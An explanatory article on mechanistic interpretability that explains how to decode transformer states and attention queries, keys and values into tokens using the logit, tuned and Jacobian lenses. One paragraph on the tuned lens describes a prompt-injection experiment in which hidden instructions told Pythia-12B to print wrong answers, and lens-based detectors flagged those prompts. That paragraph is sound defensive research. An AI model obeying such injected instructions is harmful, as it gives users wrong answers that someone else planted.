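# Decoding the residual stream and attention queries, keys and values into tokens

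## The residual stream, attention heads and the matrices that link them

Transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, turn each piece of a text into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the vectors a little, and the model predicts the next piece of text from the last layer's output. The vectors in between have no labels showing what they represent, and reading them is a task for mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this field as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. One way to read such a vector is to translate it into tokens, the entries in the model's vocabulary.

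Attention heads move information between positions in a transformer's text. A plot of a head's attention shows where the information came from, for example that the head attended from the last word to the fourth. It doesn't show what content at the last word determined what the head searched for, what content at the fourth word matched that search, or what information the head moved. Maltoni and Ferrara (2026), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, answered these questions for a small model they had trained on logic puzzles. They decoded the heads' query, key and value vectors into tokens. Explaining how this decoding works, and where it can mislead, requires some notation and a little linear algebra.

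### From tokens to logits

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. The embedding matrix W_E has one column of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up the column for the token at each position. Each layer then adds its output to this vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum at each position the residual stream. A state is the stream's value at one layer and one position. In large models d can reach tens of thousands, so a single state has room for several pieces of information in different directions, including information about tokens at other positions.

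Before a layer reads a state, it rescales it. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the state's d numbers, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain γ and adds a learned bias β:

norm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / sd(x) + β

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Some models, such as Llama 2, use a variant called RMSNorm, which omits the mean subtraction and divides by the root mean square (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Division by the standard deviation is the only step in layer normalization that is not a fixed linear map plus a constant. Elhage and colleagues therefore fold the other steps into the weights of the next matrix and track one varying scale factor per state.

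After the last layer the model normalises once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per token:

logits = W_U norm(x)

Each logit is the dot product of the state with one token's row. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum, which gives probabilities for the next token. (The logit lens applies these same steps to a state from an earlier layer.)

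Despite its name, the unembedding matrix W_U does not generally undo the embedding matrix W_E. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers, whose logits are W_U W_E applied to the current token. At best, such a model learns which token tends to follow which, so "Barack" gives "Obama" rather than "Barack". A decoded token may therefore reflect either what a vector holds or the model's prediction of the next token. Maltoni and Ferrara's model for the logic puzzles uses the same weights for both matrices, which makes it easier to decode what a vector holds.

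### One attention head

Take a head at position i that can attend to any position j up to and including i. Let x now mean the state after normalisation. The head computes a query at i, and a key and a value at every j:

q_i = W_Q x_i

k_j = W_K x_j

v_j = W_V x_j

The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, gives a score for each j. The softmax turns the scores into attention weights A_ij that sum to one:

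A_ij = softmax over j of (q_iᵀ k_j / √d_head)

With these weights the head mixes the values, and an output matrix W_O maps the mixture back to the size of the residual stream, where the layer adds it in:

output_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij v_j

Two products of these matrices recur often enough to have names. Since q_iᵀ k_j equals x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j, the QK matrix W_Qᵀ W_K scores a pair of states directly. The OV matrix W_O W_V maps the attended state to what the head writes. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends depends only on the QK matrix, while what it moves from there depends only on the OV matrix.

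| Matrix | Shape | What it maps |
|---|---|---|
| W_E | d × vocabulary | a token to its first state |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V | d_head × d | a state to a query, key or value |
| W_O | d × d_head | mixed values to the head's output |
| QK matrix, W_Qᵀ W_K | d × d | a pair of states to a score |
| OV matrix, W_O W_V | d × d | the state attended to onto what the head writes |
| W_U | vocabulary × d | the final state to logits |

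All equations from here on treat vectors as columns, as Elhage and colleagues do, and write q = W_Q x. Ferrando and colleagues treat vectors as rows and write q = x W_Q, so their matrices are the transposes of the ones in the table.

### Why a query cannot go straight through the unembedding

The obvious obstacle to decoding a query directly with W_U is its size. Elhage and colleagues worked mostly with toy models that have 12 heads of 64 dimensions each, and so a residual stream of 768 dimensions. In those models, W_U multiplies vectors of 768 numbers, so it can't multiply a query, which has only 64. Maltoni and Ferrara still call direct decoding of a query "ineffective" in their puzzle model, where the sizes match because each layer's single head has the same 128 dimensions as the stream.

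The coordinates inside a head are arbitrary. For any invertible d_head × d_head matrix M, replacing W_Q with M W_Q and W_K with M⁻ᵀ W_K (where M⁻ᵀ is the inverse of M, transposed) changes the queries and keys but not their dot products, because (Mq)ᵀ(M⁻ᵀk) = qᵀk. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) sets out this symmetry with the bias terms included. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) notes a similar symmetry for values, where replacing W_V with M W_V and W_O with W_O M⁻¹ leaves the product W_O W_V unchanged. Two models can therefore give the same output on every input but have very different query vectors. Rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of query and key coordinates according to position, restricts the choice of M. According to *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*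 (2026), M can still rotate and rescale each pair.

The residual stream, like the space inside an attention head, has no natural axes. Rotating the stream together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. W_U would rotate with the stream because it is one of those matrices, but it has no such link to the coordinates inside a head.

### Going back through the matrix

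To read a query in tokens, then, one has to go back through W_Q to a state that could have produced it. The singular value decomposition (SVD) shows how much of the state such a return trip can recover. It writes any matrix as

W = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are input directions and those of U are output directions. Within each set they have length one and stand at right angles to each other. Σ is diagonal and holds the singular values, from largest to smallest. To multiply x by W is to measure how far x reaches along each input direction, scale that amount by the singular value, and lay the result along the matching output direction. (With row vectors U and V trade places, an easy slip to make when moving between papers.)

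Suppose W_Q has the rows (1.2, 1.6) and (−0.4, 0.3). Its input directions are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), its output directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its singular values are 2 and 0.5. Suppose also that the vocabulary consists of "cat", with the unembedding row (1, 0), and "dog", with (0, 1), and that there is no normalisation. The state x = (1, 2) gives "dog" the higher logit, 2 against 1. The query is W_Q x = (4.4, 0.2), and unembedding it directly gives "cat" the higher logit, 4.4 against 0.2. This second result is meaningless, because swapping the two coordinates of every query and every key changes no attention score but gives "dog" the higher logit instead.

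The pseudoinverse makes the return trip. It reverses the roles of the directions and divides by each singular value that is not zero:

W⁺ = V Σ⁺ Uᵀ

where Σ⁺ holds the reciprocals of the nonzero singular values and leaves the zeros as they are. In the example, 4.4 / 2 = 2.2 steps along (0.6, 0.8) give (1.32, 1.76), and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 steps along (−0.8, 0.6) give (−0.32, 0.24). The sum is (1, 2), the original state, and "dog" comes out on top again. The coordinate swap now does no harm, and neither does any other choice of M, because W⁺W only projects a state onto the directions that W does not erase, and an invertible M erases nothing more.

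Real heads mostly have fewer dimensions than the stream, so the example now keeps only the first row of W_Q. The query shrinks to the single number 4.4, and the pseudoinverse returns (1.32, 1.76). This is the part of x along the one direction that still affects the query, and the rest of x can't be recovered from the query. The state (2.6, 0.8) produces the same query, although its top token is "cat". The pseudoinverse returns the shortest state that produces a given query, which here decodes to "dog". The result therefore describes the part of a state that W_Q reads, and its top token may differ from that of the full state.

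If the query matrix is square and invertible, mapping the query back through its inverse recovers the whole state, so decoding the query adds nothing to decoding the state. Maltoni and Ferrara addressed this problem in their single head by using a truncated pseudoinverse, built only from the largest singular values.

### Induction heads

One type of head serves as the standard test case for readings of this kind. Given a text in which token A was once followed by B, and in which A has just appeared again, an induction head raises the logit of B. Elhage and colleagues found such heads in transformers with two attention layers and no others, and worked out the mechanism:

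1. In the first layer, a different head attends from each token to the one before it. At the position of B it therefore adds information about A to the state.
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its query at the second A. The query carries A.
3. The key at the position of B also carries A, because W_K picks up what the earlier head put there. Query and key match, and the score is high.
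4. The value at that position carries B. The head writes it to the state at the second A, and the logit of B goes up.

A single layer cannot do this because B and the second A share no information at the start, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a "previous token" subspace at B's position, a set of directions reserved for information about the preceding token.

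The third step matters most for decoding. A correct reading of the key at B's position is A, a token from elsewhere in the text, while the value there reads as B. Both come from the same state, which holds both tokens, but a ranking of tokens for that state would not show which one the head used for matching and which one it moved.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) define induction heads by behaviour, so that the term also applies to models too large to take apart by hand. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one and raise that token's logit. They proposed that such heads account for most of a model's ability to predict later tokens better than earlier ones. Their evidence is causal in small attention-only models and mostly correlational in large ones.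 *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) tested what the heads rely on in Llama-3-8B. Blocking only the characteristic attention pattern in 1% of the induction heads hurt performance about as much as removing those heads entirely. The four steps are the minimal version of the mechanism. After Elhage and colleagues corrected a bug behind one of their diagrams, the new figure showed two of their induction heads also using a head that attends to the last several tokens instead of only the previous one.

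### Decodable information and used information

Information is decodable from a vector if some procedure can recover it, but the model uses that information only if its behaviour depends on it. Researchers encountered this difference with probes, small classifiers that they train to predict a property, such as the grammatical number of a subject, from a model's states. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports controlled tests in which a probe extracted a property with high accuracy even though the task did not need it. In amnesic probing, researchers remove the information that a probe has found and observe how the model's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises the result by saying that a probe's accuracy need not reflect how much the information matters for the task.

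Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, compared what can be decoded from a model with what the model uses, in a setting where they knew the right answer. They trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer on strings of nested brackets, in which each closing bracket must match the latest one still open. Nesting depth was decodable from the states, with a correlation of about 0.67 between probe and truth on the harder versions of the task. Deleting the directions that the probe relied on did not reduce accuracy on long-distance pairs. Blocking the second layer's attention from the closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy by 0.967 (on a scale from 0 to 1), against 0.014 for a randomly chosen link. The result is less clear-cut for queries and keys, because interventions inside the head suggest that the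 decodable directions do take part in computing the attention, even though the model can manage without them in the residual stream. The models are also tiny, and the task depends on finding one matching token. Sharma and colleagues expect that the contrast could be weaker where a model must combine several pieces of information.

A larger model, OLMo-2-1B, shows a similar split. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that a probe recovered the ideal estimate of a hidden variable from the model's states, but replacing the full state had no effect on the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes the opposite case in image models trained to count objects, where swapping certain middle-layer vectors flipped the answer although probes could decode little about the count from them. A failed decoding therefore does not show that a vector has no effect,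 since the decoder may only have used the wrong direction. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) finds this problem even in a model's own output layer. The states of Pythia-6.9B encoded a subject's grammatical number earlier in training than the output layer expressed it.

A query's decoding can emphasize a part of the query that has no effect on attention, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the softmax unchanged. If all the keys in the context share the same first coordinate, the 4.4 in the earlier query (4.4, 0.2) adds an equal amount to every score and cancels, so only the 0.2 affects where the head attends. Yet the 4.4 accounts for nearly all of the decoded state, 2.2 of its length of about 2.24.

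## Reading a state through the model's output layer

A state is easier to decode than a query because it already has the right size for the unembedding matrix. The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate state as if it were the final one, so it needs no training. Northeastern's *Week 1*, a course page on interpretability, gives an example with the text "Miles Davis plays the". Decoding the last position at increasing depths gives "thing", "jazz", "horn", "horn" and finally "trumpet".

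### The procedure

1. Run the model on a text and store its states.
2. Choose a layer, a position and a point within the layer.
3. Apply the model's final normalisation to the state, including the learned gain and bias.
4. Multiply the result by W_U, and add the output bias if the model has one.
5. Report the top tokens, or the rank, probability or logit of tokens chosen in advance.

Steps 3 and 4 together are

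lens(x) = W_U norm(x)

The best position to read depends on the question. The model predicts the next token at the last position, so readings there show how that prediction develops. Readings at other positions can show intermediate results. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), a study of models that reason in vectors instead of written steps, compares such readings with the known correct value of each step. Reading every layer takes little compute and shows whether a token persists across layers or appears in only one.

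Most transformer layers run attention first and then an MLP, a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. One reading after each layer is enough for an overview. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) took two readings per layer, one before the attention and one before the MLP, to find out which component had changed the prediction.

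The normalisation is easy to forget, and the formula on the Northeastern course page leaves it out. In the earlier two-word vocabulary, the unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". Without normalisation, the state (3, 4) gives logits of 3 and 4, and "dog" gets a probability of 73%. If the model ends with RMSNorm and a gain of (2, 1), RMSNorm first divides the state by its root mean square, about 3.54, to give (0.85, 1.13). The gain then turns this into (1.70, 1.13), and "cat" becomes the more likely word, at 64%. The division alone would not change the order, but it keeps the probabilities comparable between states of different lengths. Without it, the state (30, 40), which points in the same direction as (3, 4), would give "dog" almost 100%. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) uses the normalisation and output matrix of the model under study because it aims to test whether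 a state already lines up with that model's output.

The last choice is what to report:

| Measure | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Top token | Easy to read | Hides a runner-up with nearly the same score |
| Rank of a chosen token | Reveals a candidate before it leads | Hides how close the scores are |
| Probability of a chosen token | Has a fixed scale from 0 to 1 | Is close to zero for most tokens, whatever their logits do |
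| Logit difference between chosen tokens | Cancels anything that raises all logits equally | Depends on the choice of rival tokens |
| KL divergence from the final output | Compares whole distributions | Identifies no token |

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Another advantage of the logit difference is that it is a linear function of the state as long as the normalisation's scale factor stays fixed, so one can split it into a contribution from each component. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the usual display as a heatmap of layers against positions, with the top token printed in each cell and one number shown as a colour.

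Every cell of such a heatmap shows a token, even if the state holds nothing that a token can express. The vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, so some cells will show one that looks meaningful by chance. Tracking a token chosen in advance across many texts therefore gives better evidence than finding a striking word in one cell.

### What the lens showed in GPT-2

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in the post *interpreting GPT*. Most of its examples come from the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The plots used states after normalisation but before the learned gain and bias are applied, so their top tokens may differ from those the full procedure would give.

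The main test text was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Slightly later ones gave words of the right type, and by the middle of the network the model's final top prediction usually already ranked high. Many of the early guesses were wrong but reasonable. After "an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" at earlier layers than the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it showed "million", but the model's final top prediction was a comma, and the correct continuation was "billion".

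Early layers almost never decoded to the input token. The prediction jumped after the first layer and then approached the final output smoothly, as measured by KL divergence from that output. nostalgebraist first concluded that the model discards its input immediately, but softened this claim after readers pointed out that KL divergence is not a true distance. The jump was much smaller when measured from the input, and the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands.

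In another test, the text repeated the phrase "when people say", and the correct next token was again "plasma". At the last position, "plasma" reached the top rank only in the last few layers. At the position where "plasma" first appeared, however, it kept a high rank through much of the network. This would fit an induction head, although the post did not trace the heads. A lens reading covers only one position, so it can't show information that attention has not yet moved there.

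The lens isn't guaranteed to work, because a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and undo the rotation at the end. Its output would be the same, but its intermediate states would decode to nonsense. nostalgebraist gave two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to the state instead of replacing it, so keeping the same coordinates is the easiest option. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

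### When states do not share the final layer's coordinates

Adding up the layers shows what the lens leaves out. If f_ℓ is the output of layer ℓ and L is the number of layers, the model's logits follow from the state x_ℓ after layer ℓ as

logits = W_U norm(x_ℓ + f_{ℓ+1} + … + f_L)

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the logit lens as this formula with the outputs of all later layers set to zero. Zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice. If the later layers add roughly the same large vector to every state, the lens applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to a state without that vector, which never happens during training.

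This assumption fails badly for GPT-Neo, a family of open models that resembles GPT-2 in design. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that the lens extracted little from these models and tried a variant that keeps the last layer:

lens⁺(x_ℓ) = W_U norm(x_ℓ + f_L(x_ℓ))

The variant helped only in part. In an example from Belrose and colleagues, the lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. GPT-Neo's embeddings are also unusual. In a forum comment, Aryaman Arora reported that pairs of token embeddings in GPT-Neo 125M have an average cosine similarity of 0.960, compared with 0.225 in the smallest GPT-2. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, so a large constant vector in every embedding would produce such a high average.

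On a heatmap, this failure may appear as rows of unrelated tokens that suddenly change to sensible ones near the output. Another sign is that the same few tokens rank highest whatever the text. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over many positions and compared the result with the average final output. If the lens's predictions were merely unfinished, each token's average probability should still be about right. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, even with the last layer kept. The average outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by only 0.0068 bits, so the much weaker model showed almost none of the bias that the lens did.

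In BLOOM and OPT-125M, by contrast, the top token in more than half the layers is often the input token itself. This may be a correct reading, since the state at each position starts out as the embedding of that token, but it shows nothing about the model's prediction. Using one matrix for both embedding and unembedding doesn't automatically produce this result, because GPT-2 also does so and its early layers rarely decoded to the input token.

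The problems are milder for the Pythia models. Belrose and colleagues recorded the layer after which the top token stops changing and compared it with how late in training Pythia-12B's answer settled. One would expect harder questions to need both more layers and more training, which would make the correlation positive. With the plain lens, it was negative on two of eleven tasks, at −0.34 and −0.10. With the tuned lens, which adds a trained correction for each layer, the correlations on those two tasks were 0.59 and 0.41. The plain lens still has some value for Pythia, since it did slightly or clearly better than the tuned lens on three of the other tasks. Layer 4 causes some of the trouble in this model by introducing two coordinates with such large variance that they can dominate a reading.

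### Content without a token of its own

The lens can only rank single tokens. It still produces a ranking when the state represents a phrase, a word that the tokenizer splits into several pieces, or a fact about the sentence for which there is no word. Researchers often choose tasks that avoid this problem. For example, *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), which decodes what models compute while they process meaningless filler tokens, uses tasks whose intermediate result is a number, a chemical element or a city, so that the researchers know what to look for.

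When the assumption fails, the heatmap may show fragments. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) reads the states of models as they transliterate words from one script to another. It uses Llama-2-13B as its illustration because that model's tokenizer has single tokens for the characters of Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Llama 3's tokenizer splits these characters into bytes, so the readings from that model are fragmented.

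Readings that are fluent but in the wrong form are harder to recognise. When Llama-2-13B transliterated the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, its middle and upper layers decoded to the Latin-script pieces "ka", "adu" and "va" before the Devanagari appeared. Gurgurov and colleagues then counted how often a Latin-script piece of the word was the top token with a probability above 0.1. In Llama-3.1-8B, averages over 130 samples showed such pieces for all five target scripts. They counted only in the last ten layers, because the readings there were coherent.

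One explanation is that the model passes through a Latin-script version of the word, but others are possible. The Northeastern course page makes the same point about a similar finding, in which the middle layers of models translating from French to Chinese decode to English. The unembedding matrix, trained on mostly English text, may map almost any vector to English tokens, or the tokenizer may favour them. In either case, the lens would show English even if the model did not use it. A control with unrelated vectors of the same length would help test whether the matrix is biased.

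### Directions that the unembedding barely registers

The lens also assumes that whatever matters in a state affects the logits. This need not be true, because the W_Q, W_K and W_V of a head in a later layer can respond strongly to a direction that W_U barely responds to.

Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, used the SVD of W_U to find such directions, since a step along an input direction with a small singular value barely changes the logits. Cancedda sorted the input directions by singular value, divided them into 20 bands of equal size and called the band with the smallest values dark. In LLaMa2 13B, whose states have 5,120 numbers, the dark band contains 256 directions. With these directions as the columns of V_dark, the dark part of a state is

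x_dark = V_dark V_darkᵀ x

The limit of 5% is a convention. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that in the smallest GPT-2, the singular values drop to nearly zero around the 755th of 768. That leaves about 13 directions with almost no effect on the logits, whereas 5% of the directions would be 38.

The two-word example shows this effect if we add a third coordinate that W_U does not use. Let "cat" have the row (1, 0, 0) and "dog" the row (0, 1, 0). The states (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 20) both decode to "dog". With RMSNorm and no gain, the probability of "dog" is 68% for the first state and 52% for the second, because the large third number increases the divisor. A head whose query matrix reads only the third coordinate would produce very different queries for the two states, but the lens shows the same word for both, with a lower probability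 for the second.

To test whether models use dark directions, Cancedda removed parts of the states in LLaMa2 models and measured the loss on 405 English prompts from the web. The loss is low when a model gives the actual next token a high probability. When Cancedda filtered the output of one early MLP in LLaMa2 13B, the loss stayed high until the last 5% of directions were restored, although those directions have little direct effect on the logits.

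The reason is the attention sink. A head's attention weights must sum to one even when no position holds useful information, and models learn to put the unneeded attention on the marker at the start of the text. In LLaMa2 13B, the early MLP writes a very large and almost entirely dark vector at that position, so heads can attend to the marker without disturbing the next-token prediction. Two further experiments support this account. Filtering the start marker alone caused the same jump in loss, but swapping the dark parts of states between different texts did not. The swap leaves the start marker's state unchanged because it is identical in every text. When Cancedda kept the dark band and removed another 25% of the directions after layer 12, the loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74.

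Cancedda concluded that attention sinks are the main function of the dark directions. Later evidence suggests that these directions also support copying from earlier text. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) swapped the dark parts of every state except the start marker's, in four consecutive layers at a time. They used the standard test for induction, a sequence of 64 random tokens repeated once. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the repeated half dropped by up to 95%. As a control, they swapped enough directions from the middle of the spectrum to do the same damage to ordinary text prediction, and copying remained largely intact. The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B.

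They saw a similar pattern when a passage contradicted what the model had learned in training. Shuffling the dark parts between positions in layers 20 to 23 reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of preferring the passage's answer from 0.88 to 0.22, while the rate with the control was 0.81. On yes/no questions about cities, which came without a passage, the figure fell only from 1.0 to 0.99. For Llama, the rate on the contradictory passages fell from 0.83 to 0.65.

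The two papers' results are largely compatible. Cancedda measured average loss on ordinary text, and Kuleshova and colleagues also found that swapping dark parts changed this loss little in most layers. The swaps did hurt performance on tasks that depend on earlier text. Decoding queries and keys into tokens may therefore miss part of what induction heads need to copy earlier text.

Dark directions can affect the output without any head reading them. Stolfo and colleagues studied neurons in the last MLP that write almost exclusively to the directions with near-zero singular values. These neurons lengthen the state, so the final normalisation divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink. Holding the divisor fixed removed much of these neurons' effect on the loss, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The token ranking barely changes, so a heatmap of top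 tokens would not show the effect.

A heatmap gives no sign that dark content is missing, since the tokens can still be sensible and the predictions can still converge smoothly. A researcher can compute the share of a state's length that lies in the dark directions, ‖x_dark‖ / ‖x‖. A high share is a warning that the top tokens describe only a small part of the state. It doesn't show what the rest contains, and changing the lens may not help. *Reading Between the Dots* notes that the Jacobian lens, a corrected readout based on derivatives, reproduced the paper's plain-lens results and leaves the same directions invisible.

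### Letter counts that the model encodes but does not output

Even a correct reading of an early state may not predict the output, because later layers can still change the state. One example is the comma that replaced "million" in GPT-2. The study by Datta and colleagues examines a task in which this happens, counting how often a letter occurs in a word.

Twelve models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families answered 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers were split evenly among 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would give 33% accuracy, and most models did little better. The Qwen and Gemma base models mostly answered "1", while the LLaMA models spread their answers almost evenly.

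The correct count was nevertheless present inside the models. For each layer, Datta and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the count from the state at the word's last token, and tested it on words left out of its training. Accuracy was above 80% in most layers of all models, whether or not the model answered correctly. At the last token of the prompt, where the model has to give its answer, probe accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%, so some of the information had apparently been lost before reaching that token.

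They used the logit lens for the later part of the process. At each reading point they computed the gap

Δ_p = P(the model's answer) − P(the correct answer)

and averaged it over about 100 prompts that the model had answered wrongly. The gap grew towards the end of the network. In Qwen2.5-3B, they attributed about 4% of suppressed probability to the MLP of the second-to-last layer, 9% to the attention heads of the last layer and 8% to its MLP. In LLaMA-3.2-3B almost all of the effect came from the last MLP, at about 7.5%, and the last attention heads contributed only 0.2%. Larger models and versions trained to follow instructions showed similar profiles.

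The lens results alone don't establish Datta and colleagues' conclusion that the late layers actively suppress a correct answer. On prompts that the model got wrong, the gap between the wrong and correct digits must be positive at the output, whatever happened before. It would also grow if both digits started with a probability near zero and only the wrong one gained. A fall in the correct token's own probability or logit would be evidence for suppression. The probes don't provide this evidence, since they were trained to find the count and may use directions that have little effect on the logits through W_U. Somewhat stronger support comes from an intervention in which restoring one last-layer head of Qwen2.5-3B to its state from a correctly answered prompt made the answer worse.

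## Correcting the readout for early layers

The logit lens decodes an early state as if it were a final one. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens transform the state before decoding it. The tuned lens learns its transformation by training to predict the model's output, while the Jacobian lens computes one from derivatives. Patchscopes and the Geometric Lens instead let a model process the state further and read the output.

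### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues made two changes to the logit lens. They added a vector b_ℓ, which stands in for whatever the layers after ℓ contribute on average, and a matrix A_ℓ, which converts the coordinates of layer ℓ into those of the final layer:

tuned_ℓ(x) = W_U norm(A_ℓ x + b_ℓ)

An affine map multiplies by a matrix and then adds a constant. Each layer gets its own affine map, while the final normalisation and W_U stay unchanged.

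In the earlier two-word vocabulary, "cat" is at (1, 0) and "dog" is at (0, 1), with no normalisation. The logit lens decodes the state (1, 2) as "dog". If the later layers add about (3, 0) to every state, the model ends near (4, 2) and outputs "cat", so adding b = (3, 0) before decoding corrects the reading. If the early layer instead stores the two words in swapped coordinates, applying a matrix A that swaps them back gives (2, 1), which also decodes as "cat".

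Training changes only A_ℓ and b_ℓ:

1. Run the model on a large sample of text. At each position, record the state at layer ℓ and the final next-token distribution p.
2. Compute the tuned lens's distribution q_ℓ from the state.
3. Adjust A_ℓ and b_ℓ to reduce the average KL divergence between the two.

loss_ℓ = average over positions of Σ_v p(v) log( p(v) / q_ℓ(v) )

The sum is over all tokens v in the vocabulary. A_ℓ starts as the identity matrix and b_ℓ as zero, so the tuned lens starts as the logit lens. It is trained to match the model's own distribution, including its mistakes. If the target were the actual next token, the lens could lower its loss by using information the model never learned to use.

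Belrose and colleagues trained the maps for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens. Training a full set took under an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs. Keeping W_U fixed leaves far fewer parameters to train. For the largest GPT-2, the matrix A_ℓ has about 2.6 million entries, while a new unembedding for each layer would have 80 million. The new unembeddings they tried training needed more data and often predicted worse.

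### What the tuned lens improved in 2023

Perplexity measures how well a distribution predicts the actual next token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest model Belrose and colleagues tested, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth. Its results also varied less between models. In BLOOM-560M, the improvement held whether or not both lenses kept the model's last layer. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens was much less biased towards particular tokens than the logit lens.

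A lens trained on one model also works on fine-tuned versions of that model. Belrose and colleagues applied a lens trained on LLaMA-13B to Vicuna-13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On general text, the KL divergence between the LLaMA lens's output and Vicuna's was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than for a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On conversations, the two lenses did not differ significantly.

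They also used the lens to detect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a model's input. Pythia-12B answered multiple-choice questions, some with an added instruction to print a wrong answer. They then applied outlier detectors, fitted only to normal prompts, to the way each answer's probability changed from layer to layer. On the QNLI task, one detector scored 1.00 with the tuned lens and 0.68 with the logit lens, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The logit lens did better on SciQ, a set of science questions. A baseline that used the middle layer's states without decoding them did at least as well as the tuned lens on eight of the nine tasks, so decoding into tokens was rarely necessary for detection.

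### When a trained map predicts too well

The loss is low whenever the map predicts the output well, even if the map relies on information the model doesn't use. Suppose a state has two coordinates that are always equal in the training text, and the later layers use only the first. A map that reads the second coordinate, or averages the two, fits the training text as well as one that reads the first. On a new text where the first coordinate is 0 and the second is 1, the later layers use the 0, but the averaging map returns 0.5.

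A trained map can also give an answer before the model has computed it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a two-step question with the answer "red" and the intermediate step "Mars", the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards. The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red", but only in the upper layers. The tuned lens had apparently learned which answers tend to follow from such early states.

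In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and almost all of the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens came from the constant b_ℓ. When Gurnee and colleagues removed b_ℓ, the two lenses gave nearly the same readout. Because b_ℓ is the same for every input, it can improve predictions only in a general way, for example by raising the probability of common tokens.

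A constant alone can lower both perplexity and bias, so the 2023 improvements in those measures don't show that the tuned lens extracts more information from an early state. Belrose and colleagues' causal test is better evidence on that point. Directions important to the lens also tended to matter to the model, though the test used small Pythia models.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues' alternative, which appeared in July 2026 alongside Anthropic's post *A global workspace in language models*, has no prediction target. It measures how the final states would respond to a small change in an early state. If x_{ℓ,t} is the state at layer ℓ and position t, its effect on the final state at position t′ is the Jacobian ∂x_{final,t′} / ∂x_{ℓ,t}. This is a d × d matrix whose entry in row i and column j gives the change in the i-th number of the final state per unit of change in the j-th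 number of the early one. The lens averages these matrices over many texts, over positions t, and over every t′ from t onwards:

J_ℓ = average of ∂x_{final,t′} / ∂x_{ℓ,t}, for t′ ≥ t

jacobian_ℓ(x) = W_U norm(J_ℓ x)

To compute it:

1. Take a sample of ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens.
2. Run the model on a sequence. For each of the d numbers in the final state, add up its values over all positions and backpropagate the sum to the earlier layers. Each of these backward passes fills one row of the matrix for every layer.
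3. Average the matrices over positions and sequences.
4. Multiply any new state by J_ℓ, then normalise and unembed it as usual.

The second step uses a sum in place of an average over later positions. This changes only the overall scale of the matrix, which the normalisation removes. In Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues took the derivatives of the second-to-last layer's states, because including the last layer sometimes added noisy tokens to the readings.

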